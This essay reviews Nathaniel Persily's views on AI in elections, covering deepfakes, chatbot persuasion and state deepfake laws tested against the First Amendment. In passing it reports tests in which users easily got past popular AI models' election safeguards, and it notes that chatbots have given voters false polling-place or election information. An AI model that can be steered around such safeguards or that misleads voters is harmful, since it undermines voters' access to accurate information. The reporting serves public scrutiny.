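These effects are large by the standards of political persuasion and are evidence that AI can change minds, but they don't show that it changes election results. The participants had agreed to talk politics with a chatbot, while real voters can close the window, and a four-point shift on a scale doesn't equate to four points in the vote. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that AI persuades but still expects it to have little effect on election results in the near future. Like Persily, he worries more about a slow erosion of trust in institutions.

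Chatbots also expose a gap in Persily's maxim. It is about actors pursuing their goals, but a chatbot can mislead voters without anyone intending it. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warned two days after the midterms that a campaign's chatbot may give voters false information or make promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. Voters who consult a general chatbot face a similar risk. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), based on two rounds of tests, found that the leading services were inconsistent in directing people to their state's official election website. Persily was aware of the danger in 2024, when he advised against relying on chatbots for facts such as the location of a polling place.

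### Four cautions, two years later

Persily's slides also covered text, images, audio and video, giving a cause for concern about each and a reason not to overstate it. These cautions were reasonable in January 2024, but some are less persuasive now that convincing video is cheap to make.

Persily feared that propagandists would flood the public with AI-written text, but he cautioned that writing had never been the bottleneck and that existing defenses might work. An Iranian operation in 2026 bears out both the fear and the caution. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. The operatives closely resemble the foreign officer in Persily's essay.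 OpenAI detected the scheme and stopped it, which gives some support to his point about defenses. But besides writing the stories, AI made the reporters plausible enough to get past editors, so it also helped with distribution, which Persily had treated as the harder step.

He worried that people could not detect fake images, but took comfort that Photoshop was already good and American campaigns had not filled up with doctored pictures. This caution has held up worst. In *The Second AI Election*, Norden and Harris (2026) reported on tests of six popular AI models in which users could easily get around the election safeguards. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognize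 AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. These tests show what the tools will do when asked, but not how many voters saw the results.

Campaigns, meanwhile, became less reluctant to use AI than their past restraint had suggested. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported in September that AI-generated campaign ads were spreading, and cited a deepfake of the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico as an example of the risks.

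Persily worried about fake robocalls and audio recordings, and suggested that existing laws might cover them. That same month, a consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice and urging them to save their vote for November. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the existing robocall law applied to AI voices, and it later fined the consultant $6 million. A state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Persily was right to be uncertain, and robocall law does not cover fake recordings that spread online.

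Persily also put a question mark beside his caution about video, that mainstream media might act as a check on persuasive deepfakes. The press can still do this for a prominent claim, as it did with the Detroit crowd, but the hope is hard to reconcile with his other arguments. He had argued in 2017 that the press had lost much of its power over what people believe. In the same slides, under the heading "Overreaction as the Greater Danger", he warned against drawing attention to fakes that would otherwise do no harm, and a newspaper that debunks a video inevitably draws attention to it.

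His broader warning about distrust has held up much better. Experts told Walker they feared that voters would start to doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes. It is not yet known whether voters did so in November. Simon and Altay's review of 2024 appeared eight months after that election, and a comparable judgment on 2026 will take about as long.

### Beyond the deepfake

Persily has tried to widen the subject beyond elections. In the fall of 2025 the American Political Science Association created a task force on AI and politics, with Persily, Taeku Lee and Joshua Tucker as chairs. Its report is a book, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science* (2026), which Persily and Tucker edited as a successor to their 2020 volume on social media. Its twelve chapters, by close to 60 scholars, cover subjects that include elections, the labor market, national security and public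 administration. The editors released drafts in May 2026, months before publication. Persily explained in Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) that they felt they had to because "the topic of AI and politics is evolving so rapidly."

The editors describe any attempt to take stock in the summer of 2026 as "necessarily fraught", a more open position than the 2024 essay took. The book's recurring themes have also moved away from fakes, and include the unprecedented power of a few AI companies, the opacity of their models, bias, and the lack of agreed benchmarks. Persily had been fairly relaxed about concentration in the podcast, where he thought open models would keep the market competitive. Flanigan, Foos and colleagues (2026), in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, go further than he had on persuasion, writing that AI has shown persuasive abilities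 beyond those of traditional campaign methods. They agree with him, though, that AI's effect on democracy depends on more than its capabilities.

AI was a minor topic among many at the December 2025 seminar. Persily began with what he called the election administrator's prayer: "Oh God, whatever happens, please don't let it be close". Close results expose weaknesses that a comfortable margin hides, and he found many in 2024. Election offices had rejected about 1.2 million mail ballots, mostly over missing or mismatched signatures. More than 227 bomb threats had targeted polling places and election offices. None involved a real explosive, but he feared that threats would keep voters at home. Experienced officials were also leaving their jobs.

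His newer worries were about the federal government. An executive order required documentary proof of citizenship, which many citizens would struggle to provide. The Justice Department had asked at least 21 states for their voter registration databases. People feared that troops or immigration agents would appear at polling places, although that would be illegal. The danger he called the "nuclear option" was that the House of Representatives might refuse to seat members who had won their elections. That danger will not pass until the new House meets in January 2027. He wanted the House to settle its rules on objections to seating members in advance, the courts to rule early on the executive orders, and the states to encourage early voting in person. A month later he told The Washington Post that he was "concerned about chaos and uncertainty" in how the 2026 election would be run.

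He also urged states to count mail ballots faster, because slow counts, above all in California, leave time for false stories about ballots that arrive "late". According to Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, the Los Angeles County registrar reported that someone had used AI during California's primary the following June to alter public footage of ballot counting in support of fraud claims. They write that election officials now worry less about a fake ad for a candidate than about fake evidence for whichever conspiracy theory is spreading on election night.

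## Laws against election deepfakes: what Persily would regulate and what the First Amendment allows

State legislators moved against election deepfakes much faster than Congress did. Gardner and Cleland counted 31 states with such laws in July 2026, and other recent counts go as high as 33. The counts probably differ because of their dates and whether they include laws that courts have since blocked. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that Congress has set no rules for AI in elections and that the states have reached no consensus.

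Persily's advice to the states is in his January 2024 slides, and he has given his views on regulating AI mainly in public talks. He did not testify at the Senate Rules Committee's September 2023 hearing on AI and elections.

### What he advised

Persily closed the slides with a list of measures and asked whether they would make any difference. The first was disclosure. He thought there was a need to know who uses AI tools and how, including open-source tools and those reached through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a company's model. A voter who gets an automated campaign call knows nothing about the model behind it, and the company that runs the model may not know which campaign is using it. The use of an open model is even harder to trace, since anyone can run a copy on their own computer.

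Persily didn't specify who should have to report all this. Campaigns already report their spending, so they could report their use of AI too. Private citizens are a harder case because, as Persily pointed out in the Stanford Engineering podcast, the Constitution protects anonymous speech, and the Federalist Papers appeared under a pen name.

He also wanted to encourage labels and watermarking, which embeds a signal in AI output so that software can detect its origin. He warned that both are technically difficult and may not work fast enough to matter. A watermark helps only if the program that made the image put one in, and people who run an open model can often switch it off. A picture without a watermark may therefore still be AI-generated, but viewers may assume it is real, much as Facebook's users trusted stories without a "disputed" flag.

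Audits of AI models for accuracy and for political and racial bias came next. In the podcast, he said governments lack the expertise to enforce ambitious rules themselves. He expected private auditors to do the checking, as they do in finance. AI companies would pay for the audits, and the government would regulate the auditors to limit conflicts of interest.

Audits for political bias carry a constitutional risk. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case that Persily had flagged in his slides as a source of legal uncertainty, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with how platforms select posts to correct what the state sees as political imbalance. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers get the same protection. A law that made companies publish an audit would still be safer than one that made them fix any bias the auditors found.

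Finally, Persily wanted to curb the use of chatbots for critical facts such as where to vote. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar said she had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it had directed voters to an address on Elm Street that does not exist (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*).

In the same line of the slides, Persily called banning AI tools from politics "a fool's errand". He gave no reason there, but one may be that a general ban would stop the many legitimate uses he listed on other slides, such as raising money, getting supporters to the polls, choosing polling places, checking signatures on mail ballots and detecting fraud. A ban might also be hard to enforce, since by the time of the podcast people could download more than 60,000 variations of open models. Gardner and Cleland add that if legislators define AI narrowly, a bad actor can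 switch to another tool, and if they define it broadly, they risk banning ordinary photo editing.

Persily's "fool's errand" remark is about tools, so it doesn't show what he thinks of a law against deceptive deepfakes. He was more favorable to regulation in the podcast, where he called rules on AI in political ads "low hanging fruit" and disclosure rules against deceptive voice cloning sensible. He did not discuss any state's election deepfake law in either place.

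### How the First Amendment treats political lies

Persily teaches First Amendment law but said little about it in these talks, so this section describes the general doctrine, not his own reading of it.

Courts first ask whether a law singles out speech because of its content. A law about fake videos of candidates plainly does, so it faces strict scrutiny, the hardest test. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. Judges are especially wary of limits on political speech because the officials who enforce them have a stake in what voters hear.

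The First Amendment can protect speech even when it is a lie. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a member of a California water board had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, which was then a federal crime. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices found the law unconstitutional, but for different reasons. Four wrote that speech does not lose protection merely because it is false, and suggested that the government could expose such liars with an online list of medal winners. Two applied a less strict test and still thought the law too broad. States can punish fraud and defamation because those lies involve a definite injury, either a loss to someone who relied on the lie or damage to someone's reputation.

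A lie about when or how to vote is closer to fraud. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, described to the 2023 hearing an old leaflet in which people whose last names began with A through L were told to vote on Tuesday and everyone else on Wednesday. Anyone can check the date of an election, and a voter who believes the leaflet may miss the chance to vote. A court can punish the lie without judging a political argument. The Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that it did not doubt states' power to prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures.

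Convictions are still hard to get. In 2025 an appeals court overturned the conviction of Douglass Mackey, who had posted images in 2016 telling Clinton supporters they could vote by text message. The court found that prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. The consultant behind the fake Biden robocall was acquitted after his lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary and that Biden was not on the ballot.

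Courts usually uphold disclosure rules more readily than bans because the speaker can still speak. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, eight justices upheld rules requiring sponsors to identify themselves in ads, using a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. But that test applies to campaign finance. In 1995, the Court had struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applies strict scrutiny even to transparency laws if they compel noncommercial speech. A rule requiring ads to name their sponsors is therefore easier to defend than one requiring a label that says a video is fake.

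### California's two laws

California tried both banning election deepfakes and requiring labels on them. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as Mr Reagan, published a mock campaign ad, labeled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice like this should be illegal, and he signed two bills on September 17. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). X and the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, also challenged the laws.

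The first law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block "materially deceptive" content that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral chances (MediaPost, *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*). Judge John Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025 (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He relied on the platforms' Section 230 immunity. Congress could remove that immunity, but the challengers argue that the First Amendment would block the law anyway.

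The second, AB 2839, applied to the people who made or shared the fakes. It covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. During that time, the law barred people from knowingly and with malice distributing fake audio or video that a reasonable person would take for authentic and that was likely to hurt a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue. Satirists had to label such material in type so large that the label would often have filled the screen.

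Mendez blocked this law provisionally in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The Washington Times (2024) quoted Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, who thought the judge seemed "very skeptical" of restricting even deliberate lies in campaigns. Mendez made the block permanent the next year, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he found serious faults in how it went about it:

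- The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate and allowed fakes that flattered one, which is discrimination by viewpoint.
- Candidates could post labeled deepfakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air labeled ones, while most other people could not.
- Nobody could reliably predict what would harm a candidate. The state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris video was illegal.
- The compulsory label on satire would "kill the joke".
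- California had not shown that narrower measures would fail. It could have covered only lies about the time, place or manner of voting, or let only the candidates who were harmed sue.

Mendez cited Volokh for the narrower rule on voting procedures. Volokh thinks such a rule might raise fewer problems, but he would make lies about election campaigns and government officials immune from liability.

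The ruling is less convincing on counterspeech. Mendez credited evidence that crowdsourced fact-checks, such as X's Community Notes, already work at scale. California's expert replied that false content spreads too quickly for governments to counteract, and the 2024 study of viral news that Persily co-wrote partly supports this. But strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, so uncertain evidence counts against the law. Mendez was also generous to California in accepting that deepfakes change how people vote, since there was little evidence of this in 2024.

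California appealed in September 2025. The briefs deal with AB 2655, and no ruling had appeared by August 2026. Mendez found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional, but his order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement by state officials, so another satirist would need a separate court ruling to get the same protection.

### When a disclosure rule fails

Results elsewhere have been mixed:

| Law | What it does | Position in 2026 |
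|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, 2024 | Bans "materially deceptive" media that risk harming a candidate or changing how people vote | A federal judge struck it down in January |
| Montana, 2025 | Requires a disclosure on deepfakes close to an election | A federal judge blocked its use against two plaintiffs in September |
| Minnesota, 2023 | Bans deepfakes meant to influence an election | An appeals court left it enforceable in February |
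| Texas, 2019 | Bans fake videos made to deceive and to hurt a candidate or sway the result, in the last 30 days before an election | Still in force, with no challenge like California's |

The Hawaii ruling closely resembles the one in California. The Hawaii judge also found that the law discriminated by content and speaker, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Minnesota's success tells us less than it seems to, because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction and the court counted the delay against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

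Montana matters most for Persily's preferred remedy. A political committee called Accountability in State Government had added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in its flyers. Three candidates complained to the state, as AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* recounts. The official in charge concluded that the flyers were satire and needed no disclaimer, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. But he had investigated first, and the committee feared another investigation.

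Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's deepfake law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and was not narrow enough. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, says the law required disclosures, while Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, says it prohibited misrepresenting candidates' positions. The descriptions differ because legislators wrote the rule as a ban with exceptions (Montana Code Annotated, *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications*, 2025). A simple labeling requirement might fare better in court. The order is preliminary, and the judges who ruled against California, Hawaii and Montana all sit in the Ninth Circuit, so courts elsewhere may disagree.

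### The Talarico video

A video that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released in 2026 is a good test case for deepfake laws. In it, an AI-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, delivers a monologue the real Talarico never gave. A small label reads "AI Generated".

Under a ban like AB 2839, a court would ask whether a reasonable viewer would take the video for authentic. The committee could point to the label, and Talarico could answer that few people would notice it. If he won that argument, the ban would still have to survive strict scrutiny. The Texas law is narrower. It covers a 30-day window before an election, and the video was already circulating by September, before the window for the November election opened. The label also makes it harder to prove an intent to deceive.

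A disclosure rule would require nothing beyond what the committee had already done, unless it also set a minimum size for the label. Mendez found California's required label too large, citing an earlier decision against a compulsory warning that took up 20 percent of an advertisement. Legislators would need a label that viewers can read but that leaves room for the message. They would have a stronger case for requiring one from a party committee than from Kohls, because a committee must already identify itself in its ads.

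Defamation law would probably help Talarico least, and any verdict would come long after the election. As a public figure, he would have to prove that the committee damaged his reputation with a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The committee certainly knew the performance was fake, but if the script fairly reflected things he had said or written, a court might not find its substance false. He would have a better claim if the script invented a position for him, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that an altered quotation can be defamatory if it materially changes the speaker's meaning.

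### Where Persily stands

Trevor Potter, a former Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission, argued for stronger rules at the 2023 hearing. Federal law already prohibits candidates from fraudulently posing as a rival's spokesman, and he wanted Congress to extend this to everyone. He also proposed banning the use of AI for electoral fraud and requiring labels on content that AI had materially altered. Klobuchar was promoting similar bills, including one she wrote with the Republican Josh Hawley to ban deceptive deepfakes of candidates. Potter said that nobody has a First Amendment right to defraud voters intentionally. That is true of fraud as courts define it, but Mendez held that an intent to deceive is not enough unless someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury.

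The Brennan Center's Daniel Weiner and Lawrence Norden took a similar position in 2023, recommending labels for most political deepfakes and bans for a few kinds, such as fakes that mislead people about how to vote. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) went further and defended AB 2839.

Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer who testified beside Potter, is on the other side of the California litigation. He wrote FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), which asks the Ninth Circuit to uphold the ruling against AB 2655. The economist John Cochrane objects to AI regulation more broadly, arguing in "AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax" (2024) that regulators cannot foresee what a new technology will do and that government censorship threatens democracy more than AI does. Volokh worries in "Generative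 AI and Political Power" (2024) that as people put political questions to chatbots instead of search engines, the few companies that build chatbots gain influence over public debate, a problem that laws about fake videos do not address.

Both essays appeared in a collection that Persily co-edited, and he agrees with parts of each. He shares Cochrane's impatience with panic, but said in the podcast that giving technologists free rein was "inviting real risk". His proposed audits for political bias would at least expose the kind of influence that concerns Volokh. On election ads, he is closest to Potter, who calls for labels, though Persily is more doubtful that they work.

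Montana's experience suggests that even this "low hanging fruit" is hard to achieve. Gardner and Cleland offer the version most likely to survive, a disclosure rule that covers campaigns, parties, political committees and their paid consultants whether or not they used AI. Such a rule would have little effect on the anonymous accounts and foreign operatives that Persily has studied since 2016.
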